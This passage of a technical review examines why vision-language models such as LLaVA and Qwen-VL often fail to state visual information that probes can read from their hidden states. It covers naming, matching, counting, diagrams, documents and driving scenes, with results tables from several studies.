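CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet and Caltech101 hardly depends on these counts, so the categories with high counts aren't simply easier to recognise. The result for flowers is less clear, because the correlation is almost as high for CLIP as for LLaVA. After LLaVA was trained on ImageNet, where the categories are evenly sized, the correlation between these counts and its ImageNet accuracy fell to −0.02.

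A missing link between the image and the name could explain these results, but so could a bias against rare names. A name that is rare in LLaVA's training data is probably rare in other text too, so the language model may be less likely to write it whatever the picture shows. The corrected name scores described earlier remove part of this bias. They raised accuracy on ImageNet, which suggests that the bias causes some of the errors, but accuracy was still far below the probe's.

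The frequency pattern was found in one old model, and later models vary widely in how well they name ImageNet objects. Kisel and colleagues, using a scoring rule that accepts near matches, scored the free answers of LLaVA-OneVision at 62.0% and those of PaliGemma 2 at 37.1%.

### A repair made before the language model

Zhang and colleagues retrained LLaVA's projector on labelled pictures while keeping the language model and its output layer frozen. LLaVA's stated answers then reached 85.7% on ImageNet, slightly above the encoder baseline. On the three smaller collections, they also trained the language model along with the projector, using LoRA, but this added only 0.3 points on each. On ImageNet, the joint training was unstable and never produced a usable model.

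They then replaced the labels with captions. GPT-4 wrote a short caption for each training picture and had to include the category name, as in "A guinea pig playing in the grass". After training, an answer counted as correct if the model's own caption included the right name.

| Image set | No extra training | Trained on captions | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 5.9 | 92.0 | 97.6 |
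| Stanford Cars | 0.0 | 85.4 | 90.4 |
| Caltech101 | 47.1 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training text must include the name but that the type of text matters little. This is fair when the trained models are compared with the original model, but the one trained on captions makes more than three times as many errors on flowers as the one trained on labels. Some of these errors may be captions that describe the flower without naming it.

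They describe the original problem as information that the model has but can't decode. It would be more accurate to say that the original projector delivered the category in a form that a probe can read but the language model can't turn into a name. Their description suggests a fault at the end of the process, where a hidden state becomes a word, but the repair changed only the vectors that enter the language model, and the same frozen layers then produced the right names. The output layer's rows for those names must therefore have been good enough already.

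But the new projector may have done more than change the form. It has enough weights to learn the categories itself and send the language model a signal that works like the word "beagle" whenever the picture shows a beagle. In that case, training linked pictures to names one name at a time. If the projector instead learned a general translation from pictures to words, it should also help with names missing from its training data.

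### Names the projector never met

Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) tested this in *Prompt the Unseen* with Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with a labelled box around each object. They sorted the labels by meaning into two groups of 1,780 and 1,246 names and trained a projector, a single linear layer, on about 700,000 examples from the larger group. The encoder and the language model stayed frozen. They then gave the model a box in a new photograph and four possible names from the same group, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

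| Encoder | Language model | Names in training | Names not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.2 | 74.2 |
| DINOv2 | Llama 3.2, 3B | 84.2 | 72.7 |
| MAE | Llama 3.2, 3B | 77.3 | 66.9 |
| CLIP | Qwen3, 1.7B | 79.4 | 67.6 |
| CLIP | Qwen3, 0.6B | 74.9 | 59.4 |

Jung and colleagues report that accuracy on new names is 79% to 88% of accuracy on trained ones. Lucky guesses slightly inflate these figures. The range is 69% to 83% if we count only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

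The projector learned something general. DINOv2 and MAE learned from images alone, so their projectors could not have relied on the encoder already linking images to words. For the same total number of examples, training also worked better with all the names and fewer examples of each than with fewer names and all their examples.

The new names included "beach", "boat", "cabinet" and "clock", and the wrong options were random, so a rough translation was often good enough. Separating two species of gull requires a much more precise one. LLaVA-1.5 chose correctly between two flower names only 67.1% of the time, even though a probe could tell all 102 flowers apart almost perfectly. For narrow categories, the translation may therefore exist but be too imprecise.

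### Shapes and faces with and without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks that the model answers with a letter rather than a name. The model sees a marked item in one picture and has to find its match among four items in a second picture. Some items, such as stars, circles and celebrities, have familiar names, while others, such as computer-generated squiggles and invented faces, do not. For photographed objects, the researchers also distinguished parts with well-known names, such as a bicycle's pedal, from points without one, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame.

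They compared the answers with a simple reading of the hidden states, which picks the candidate whose hidden states are most similar to those of the marked item. This reading involves no training, so the sceptics' worry that a probe learns from its labels doesn't apply. However, it uses the best layer for each test, which inflates its score somewhat. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 25%.

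| Model | Items | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Common shapes | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Squiggles | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Known faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |
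| Qwen3-VL-8B | Named parts | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unnamed points | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |

The larger model's better answer is 29.0 points behind the hidden states on squiggles, but only 0.1 points behind on common shapes. Step-by-step reasoning makes its answers on squiggles worse, apparently because the model invents descriptions of the squiggles and then relies on them. The faces are weaker evidence because the gap is similar for unknown faces (8.4 points) and known ones (7.6 points). The hidden states also separate unknown faces less well, so much of the difference in the answers is unrelated to names. On object parts, InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma 3 4B did not show the pattern, but both scored close to chance.

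Shahgir and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the image tokens, to see which word each hidden state was closest to. For a star in Gemma 3 12B, the words were unrelated to the picture up to about layer 30. Then came rough descriptions such as "triangle" and "pointed", and at about layer 34 the word "star". For a squiggle, one of the words was "legs". Across many pictures, they measured how much the sets of words for two items, A and B, differed:

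D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

D is 1 if the two sets share no words and 0 if they are identical. In both Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, D was higher for known shapes and faces than for unknown ones from layer 4 onwards.

To test whether a missing name causes the failure, the researchers taught two smaller models names for ten squiggles. The lessons used single pictures with one or two shapes and questions such as "What is this shape called?", and never involved matching shapes between two pictures. The names were random strings such as "5F1FT3", human names such as "Mary", or ordinary words such as "brick". The table shows how well the models matched squiggles after these lessons when answering directly.

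| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Random strings | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| Human names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Ordinary words | 86.0 | 50.5 |

Every set of names helped, though the best set differed between the two models. In its step-by-step answers, Qwen3-VL-2B now called the marked squiggle a stack of bricks and looked for another one. This is the best evidence that supplying a missing link between a shape and a name can make existing visual detail usable. It doesn't fully isolate this effect, because the lessons also improved matching by hidden states, so Qwen3-VL-2B got better at telling the squiggles apart as well as naming them.

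Training can also make the detail usable without a name. Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B on 1,000 pairs of pictures with matching squiggles, without any names. It then matched new squiggles of the same complexity with 98.7% accuracy and simple mazes with up to 99.4%, but its accuracy fell to 62.8% on the most complex mazes. This model matched squiggles better than the one that had learned ordinary words, although the logit lens showed less distinct words in it.

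Shahgir and colleagues call the original failure a learned shortcut. The models usually solve visual problems by turning what they see into words, and they keep doing so when they have no suitable word. A dog breed differs from a squiggle because its name has probably appeared many times in the language model's training text. But if LLaVA has no link from a beagle's appearance to that name, the beagle is much like a squiggle it has not yet been taught to name.

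### Drawing what the name means

Some recent models can generate pictures as well as interpret them, so the link can also be tested in the other direction, from name to picture. Yu and colleagues trained linear probes on the visual features of three such models and tested the probes on real pictures. They then had each model draw the categories from their names and ran the probes on the drawings. The table gives the percentage of real pictures, then of drawings, that the probes classified correctly.

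| Image set | UniWorld-V1 | BAGEL | BLIP3-o |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 86.02 / 64.89 | 82.43 / 36.59 | 85.79 / 65.29 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 62.79 / 27.00 | 53.70 / 13.33 | 79.53 / 36.39 |
| Flowers102 | 99.33 / 81.07 | 98.95 / 65.82 | 99.62 / 85.49 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that a model can tell fine-grained categories apart without connecting their names to the right appearance. Their examples include drawings that lack the defining features of the bird or aircraft named in the prompt.

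The drop exaggerates the problem to some extent. The drawings may differ from photographs in ways that confuse a probe, and a model may know what a Boeing 707 looks like but draw it badly. Many links do exist, since the probe recognised about 65% of the birds drawn by two of the models, compared with the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 birds. The links are weakest for aircraft, which are also the hardest for the probes to separate in photographs.

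### The habit of giving a general name

The best evidence for a habit comes from Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to name the main object in pictures of flowers, food, pets, cars and aircraft, without giving it a list of names. A second language model sorted the answers into levels, including wrong, generic ("dog" for a Samoyed), less specific ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler) and specific. Most answers were correct but too general. For cars and aircraft, almost 75% were generic.

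When the model answered each question 64 times, the best of the 64 answers was much more specific and more often correct than a single answer. Angheben and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but rarely uses it, perhaps because general words are so much more common in its training data. However, they used the correct label to pick the best answer, so lucky guesses count. Suppose a model recognises an airliner but can only guess among 20 similar types. Each guess has a 5% chance of being right, and the chance that at least one of 64 is right is

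1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

The training experiment is more convincing. The model wrote several answers for each training picture and received a reward for those that were as specific as the best of them. If its best answer was "warbler", guessing a species would have earned no extra reward. All the training pictures showed birds, but the model's answers also became more specific for the other kinds of object, and no more of them were wrong than before. Bird pictures can't teach a model the names of cars or flowers, so it must already have had some of the links between how these objects look and what they are called, and failed to use them. Simply asking for a specific answer also produced narrower names, but more of them were wrong.

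Results from He, Geng and Peng, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model to compare candidate names, support the same conclusion. On categories outside the training set, their model was 15.59 points more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way to give the label, and 10.05 points more accurate than one trained with rewards but without the reasoning. None of these models had labels for the new categories, so the difference must come from how they arrived at an answer.

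A model can also habitually favour one narrow name over another. Yu and colleagues asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about bird species, half with the right name and half with the name of another bird. Accuracy was nearly 90% for some species but only about 30% for others. A model with no link between a species and its name should be right about half the time, so a score of 30% means that it said yes to the wrong names more often than to the right one. Yu and colleagues found that the species were almost absent from LLaVA's visual training data, so they attribute the differences mainly to preferences that the language model already had. Fine-tuning with equal numbers of examples made accuracy high for all the species, which suggests that none of them is too hard to learn.

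Words in the question can also override what the model sees. When Yu and colleagues added a misleading remark, such as that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 71.49% to 28.69% on yes-or-no questions about birds and from 74.04% to 63.01% on multiple-choice questions. However, trusting a user's remark is different from a habit the model shows without one.

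### When a familiar answer replaces the right one

A habit could also lead the model to compute the right answer and then replace it with a familiar one. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, report signs of this in counting. They used 197 pairs of pictures, each with one normal picture and one edited to change a count, such as an ostrich with a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer after the edit.

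For each layer, the researchers trained a small nonlinear probe to predict a count (1 to 9) from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. They then applied the probes to edited pictures for which the model gave the familiar count. A probe in an intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In later layers, the probes favoured the familiar count.

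The late probes may not show that the true count has disappeared. Zhou and colleagues trained the probes only on pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly, so the true count always matched the model's answer. A probe near the output could have learned to predict that answer instead of the true count. A high probability in one intermediate layer is also a fairly easy test to pass, because it could occur in any of several layers.

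To find where the edit began to affect the answer, Zhou and colleagues replaced the last token's hidden state in the normal run with the one from the edited run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the scores moved from the familiar count towards the true one. Swaps in the early and middle layers had little effect. The average shift jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 of 36, almost entirely because of attention, and reached 0.301 at the output. Even the full shift raises the odds of the true count against the familiar one by only about a third, which is rarely enough to change the answer.

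An early swap changes only the last token. The image tokens still come from the normal picture, so later layers can gather the familiar count from them again and overwrite the swapped state. The model may therefore use the count at that early stage even though early swaps have a weak effect.

Zhou and colleagues tested only counts, and nobody seems to have shown the same sequence for categories, with the right breed or species leading in the middle layers and then losing to a familiar name. Categories also differ from counts because the familiar name can be correct. "Dog" is true of a beagle, while two legs is the wrong answer for the edited ostrich, so a hidden state can represent both "dog" and "beagle" without conflict. The flower probe on LLaVA-1.5's last token suggests the model often does something similar. The species was still readable at the point where the model chose its first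 word, so a familiar name had not replaced it in the hidden state.

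## The same gap in tasks other than naming

If an assistant failed only because it lacked the right names, it should do well on questions whose answer is "left", "two" or "B", since these are common in any training text. Several groups have compared probes with stated answers on such questions and found that a gap often remains. This suggests that assistants have a broader difficulty using visual information. Vocabulary may still matter, since Shahgir and colleagues found that even when models answered with a letter, they did better on shapes that have names.

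### Matching points and judging depth

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) uses six tasks that need no expert knowledge. In three, the model sees a marked point in one picture and must pick the matching point from four in another. The match may be the same part of a different animal, a part with the same use, or the same spot under different light. In the other three, the model must pick which of two objects is closer, which picture shows a different object from the rest, or which of two paintings shares the style of a third.

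Fu and colleagues tested assistants that combined the language model Vicuna with different encoders. Training had changed only the projector. They read the encoder's answer on the matching tasks by picking the candidate point whose patch vector had the highest cosine similarity to that of the marked point. They also compared vectors directly for the style and odd-picture-out tasks, and used a trained network only for depth. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the encoders.

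| Task | Guessing | DINOv2 encoder | Answer | Answer, blank picture | CLIP encoder | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same part | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 |
| Same use | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| Same spot | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 |
| Depth | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| Odd picture out | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 |
| Art style | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 |

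Apart from depth, accuracy is close to or below what guessing would give. A model that prefers certain answer letters whatever the picture shows can score below 25% if those letters are correct less often than the others. Fu and colleagues found such preferences, which looked much the same when the picture was blank.

The same readings worked on the image tokens throughout the projector and the language model, with a sharp drop only in the last layer for some tasks. Five of the six readings used no labelled examples, so there is little reason to worry that a probe learned the task from its labels. But the readings still had an advantage over the model, because Fu and colleagues gave them the positions of the marked points and the right procedure for comparing them, while the model had to find the labelled circles and work out what to compare.

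The researchers then looked for the weak point by training different parts. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt and training them on 1,000 examples helped only a little. Next they used LoRA on the encoder, the projector or the language model, with 5,000 examples per task and 16.7 million trainable weights each time. Tuning the language model helped most on most tasks. It also weakened the preference for certain letters, which they measured as

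D = ½ Σ |p(letter) − q(letter)|

where p is the share of the model's answers that use a letter and q is the share of questions for which it is correct. For matching parts, D fell from 0.34 to 0.08 after they tuned the language model, but rose to 0.39 after they tuned the projector. They conclude that the language model makes poor use of visual features that are readily available.

In Zhang and colleagues' naming experiment, by contrast, training the projector alone was enough to make LLaVA-1.5 name flowers accurately. A projector of this type converts each patch separately, so it can turn a flower's appearance into something that works like a name, but it can't compare a point in one picture with a point in another. The language model has to make that comparison.

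### Arrows in diagrams

In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) drew simple diagrams of five shapes joined by arrows and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about them. The model gave the right colour for a shape 95.5% of the time. It was right only 53.9% of the time about the direction of an arrow, and 55.9% of the time about whether a two-step path led from one shape to another. Guessing would score 50% on either of these two questions.

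Yoshida and colleagues trained linear probes on single hidden states at every layer. In early runs, some probes scored 100% on colour by outputting whatever colour was in the patch, whether or not it belonged to the right shape. They fixed this by adding diagrams that lacked the shape in question, for which the probe had to output "absent".

The new probes beat guessing on arrow direction and paths, so Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the signals are present but the model fails to use them. The evidence for these two properties is weak. In the encoder, the probes scored close to chance, and the researchers themselves say that linear probes capture both properties poorly. They also picked the best-scoring position for each set of 200 test diagrams. A probe that detected only the presence of an arrow would get its direction right half the time, and the best of many such positions would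 beat 50% by luck.

Where the model already answered well, replacing the hidden states from which probes could read a shape's outline reduced accuracy by up to 55.7 points more than replacing the same number of random ones. For arrow direction and paths, the model's answers were already so close to guessing that the test was uninformative. On flowcharts, it scored exactly 50.0% on both tasks, as it would if it always gave the same answer.

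### Words, layouts and charts in documents

The gap is clearer in documents. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) asked three assistants yes-or-no questions and trained a probe at every layer on 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples per task. The best probe outperformed the stated answer for every model and task. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with probes on the last token, before and after they fine-tuned all layers of its language model on the same kind of question.

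| Example question | Answer | Best probe | Answer, tuned | Best probe, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the background black? | 67.96 | 92.78 | 92.29 | 96.60 |
| Is the text "Spencerlan"? | 54.43 | 79.84 | 68.06 | 84.39 |
| Is the boxed region a title? | 66.50 | 92.89 | 83.42 | 92.94 |
| Is pale green the minimum? | 63.34 | 70.48 | 66.54 | 72.15 |

Fine-tuning, which also gives the model labelled examples, closes 83% of the gap for colours and shapes and 64% for page layout, but only 36% for words and 21% for charts. Kawasaki and colleagues conclude that a lack of fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the gap. The probes often did best in the middle layers, and the researchers suggest that later layers adapt the hidden state for choosing the next word, which may weaken the signal. Training selected layers sometimes worked better than training all of them. Tuning the lower layers and then the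 middle layers raised accuracy on page layout to 88.31%.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates the original gap. Kawasaki and colleagues kept only the 22% of items that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got wrong, and the larger Qwen model may share many of those errors. If the smaller model's errors were on the yes-or-no questions themselves, the correct answer is always the opposite of the one it gave. A probe could then score well by detecting what leads a Qwen model to answer yes and predicting the opposite. However, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-NeXT, which belong to other model families, also showed a gap.

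### Perceptual and cognitive failure in traffic scenes

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) divides wrong answers into two types. In a perceptual failure, a linear probe can't recover the necessary information from the model's last layer. In a cognitive failure, the probe can recover it, but the model still answers wrongly.

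They used a driving simulator to make scenes that differed in only one respect, such as which of a truck's blinkers was on. They trained the probes on some simulated towns and tested them on another, with 50 pictures for each possible answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for objects five metres away. The encoder probe uses the average of all patches, and the last-layer probe uses only the last token.

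| Question | Model | Encoder probe | Last-layer probe | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which blinker is on? | InternVL3.5-2B | 53.9 | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Which blinker is on? | Qwen3-VL-2B | 52.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Which blinker is on? | Ovis2.5-2B | 57.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| How many traffic barrels? | InternVL3.5-2B | 73.8 | 96.1 | 74.2 |
| Which way is the pedestrian walking? | Qwen3-VL-2B | 58.0 | 60.5 | 45.0 |

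InternVL3.5's answers about the blinker show a clear cognitive failure. "Left" and "right" are ordinary words, so a missing name can't explain it. Qwen3-VL's answers about the pedestrian are closer to a perceptual failure, though that term can mislead because its definition considers only the last layer. For nearby objects, Theodoridis and colleagues found some information about direction in the encoder and attributed the failure to the language model not using it.

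The wording of the question also affects which failures count as cognitive. The scores in the table come from a prompt that listed the possible answers. Without the list, and with the probabilities of "left" and "right" compared directly, Qwen3-VL's accuracy on blinkers fell from 100% to 52%, which created a gap of almost 50 points where there had been none.

Part of the problem may be that the model splits the probability of one answer among several word pieces. Theodoridis and colleagues trained a small classifier on the word scores. In some cases it nearly closed the gap by using variants such as "tw" for "two", but in others it extracted nothing useful from the scores. They suggest that better training to connect visual features with language could reduce cognitive failures, while perceptual failures may need a better encoder.

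The probes seem to have learned more than quirks of the simulator. On real photographs, they detected pedestrians with 81.5% to 97.6% accuracy. Pushing InternVL3.5's hidden states along the blinker direction also changed its description of the blinker in 26 of 31 usable cases. The model can evidently use this direction when it describes a scene, even though it answered the direct question no better than chance.

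Studies of counting disagree about whether the language model loses the count. Chandhok and colleagues asked how many objects, from one to four, appeared in artificial scenes. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, probes reached 93.0% on the encoder and 94.0% on the projector, but only 81.0% on the language model, the same as the stated answer. The 13-billion-parameter version scored lower, at 73.0% for the language-model probe and 73.8% for the answer. They conclude that the language model loses the count. In the traffic study, by contrast, InternVL3.5's last token contained the number of barrels far more reliably than its answers did. As with dog breeds, Chandhok and colleagues may have probed the reply rather than the hidden state that produced it.

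### Class averages as a benchmark

A Bongard puzzle shows six pictures that follow a rule, such as a person jumping on a motorcycle, and six that break it. The task is to decide which group a new picture belongs to. Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, averaged the encoder's vectors for each group, which gives c₊ for the pictures that follow the rule and c₋ for those that break it. A new picture with vector v follows the rule, according to this classifier, if

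cos(v, c₊) > cos(v, c₋)

The classifier's accuracy is called the Linear Separability Ceiling. It is a fairer comparison than most probes because the classifier is trained only on the twelve labelled pictures that the model also gets in its prompt.

Most of the assistants that Vompa and colleagues tested did not clearly beat this benchmark. On one collection, Phi-3.5 scored 59.0% against a ceiling of 84.0%. Much of that difference came from the layout of the prompt, since the same model scored 79.4% when the prompt grouped the pictures by category at the end. The researchers then trained a few extra vectors placed after the pictures, and accuracy rose to 94.2%. These vectors could not change the image tokens, so the image tokens were already good enough for these puzzles.

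On puzzles about people's actions with objects, the extra vectors raised accuracy only from 52.1% to 63.2%, below the ceiling of 71.9%. Training the model's weights with LoRA raised accuracy to 78.6%. Vompa and colleagues attribute the original failures to a poor fit between the visual vectors and the language model's reasoning. They say some puzzles need only a better prompt to activate an existing skill, while others require changes to the model.

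### Stated answers that beat a probe

A model can score above its "ceiling." Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 93.6% on the first collection, where its ceiling was 86.8% and people scored 91.0%. The same classifier, applied to the model's final image representations, scored only 74.8%.

Chandhok and colleagues found a larger reversal on questions about whether one object was above, below, left or right of another. LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 74.0% of these questions correctly, while probes on its encoder and projector reached only about 50%. They conclude that the encoder is weak at spatial tasks and that assistants need better encoders.

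The probes were at a disadvantage, however, because the encoder never receives the question. If a dog is to the left of a bench, the correct answer is "left" when the question is about the dog and "right" when it is about the bench. A probe on the encoder can detect that the objects are side by side, but it may have no information about which one the question is about. It could then only narrow the four answers to two, and would score about 50% even with a perfect encoder.

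Averaging the patches can also remove information about position. Suppose a lit blinker produces the vector a and an unlit one produces b, wherever they are in the picture. The average is (a + b)/2 whether the left or the right blinker is on, so no probe could tell the two pictures apart. Averaging each half of the picture separately gives (a, b) when the left blinker is on and (b, a) when the right one is, which a linear probe can separate. When Theodoridis and colleagues did this for Ovis2.5, accuracy on the blinkers rose from 57.7% in the last encoder layer to roughly 92% in the best cases. The language model receives the patches one by one, so it doesn't lose this information to averaging as the first probe did.

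Even with all the relevant numbers, a linear probe can't compute every answer. Suppose x and y are each either 1 or −1, and the answer is "yes" when they are equal. A linear probe says yes when

w₁x + w₂y + b > 0

To classify (1, 1) and (−1, −1) correctly, a linear probe with bias b must give both a positive score. Those scores add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The scores for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) must both be negative, and they also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No linear probe can meet both conditions, but a language model with several nonlinear layers can.

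The language model can also make up for weak visual vectors. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, blocked some of the attention in three assistants with CLIP encoders. When this left the visual vectors with less information about the surrounding picture, the language model could largely compensate.

At the last token after the last layer, probe accuracy is close to an upper limit on the accuracy of the stated answer. If the answer is one of two single-token words, the output layer chooses between them by comparing two linear scores. The output layer's rows for those words therefore form a linear probe, and the best possible linear probe on that hidden state does at least as well. A trained probe can do worse only if its training was imperfect. In the traffic study's results for nearby objects, the stated answer was at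 most 1.2 points more accurate than the last-token probe, but up to 47.2 points more accurate than the encoder probe.

The encoder baseline in the naming studies is therefore a useful reference, but a model can exceed it, as Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned LLaVA did on birds.
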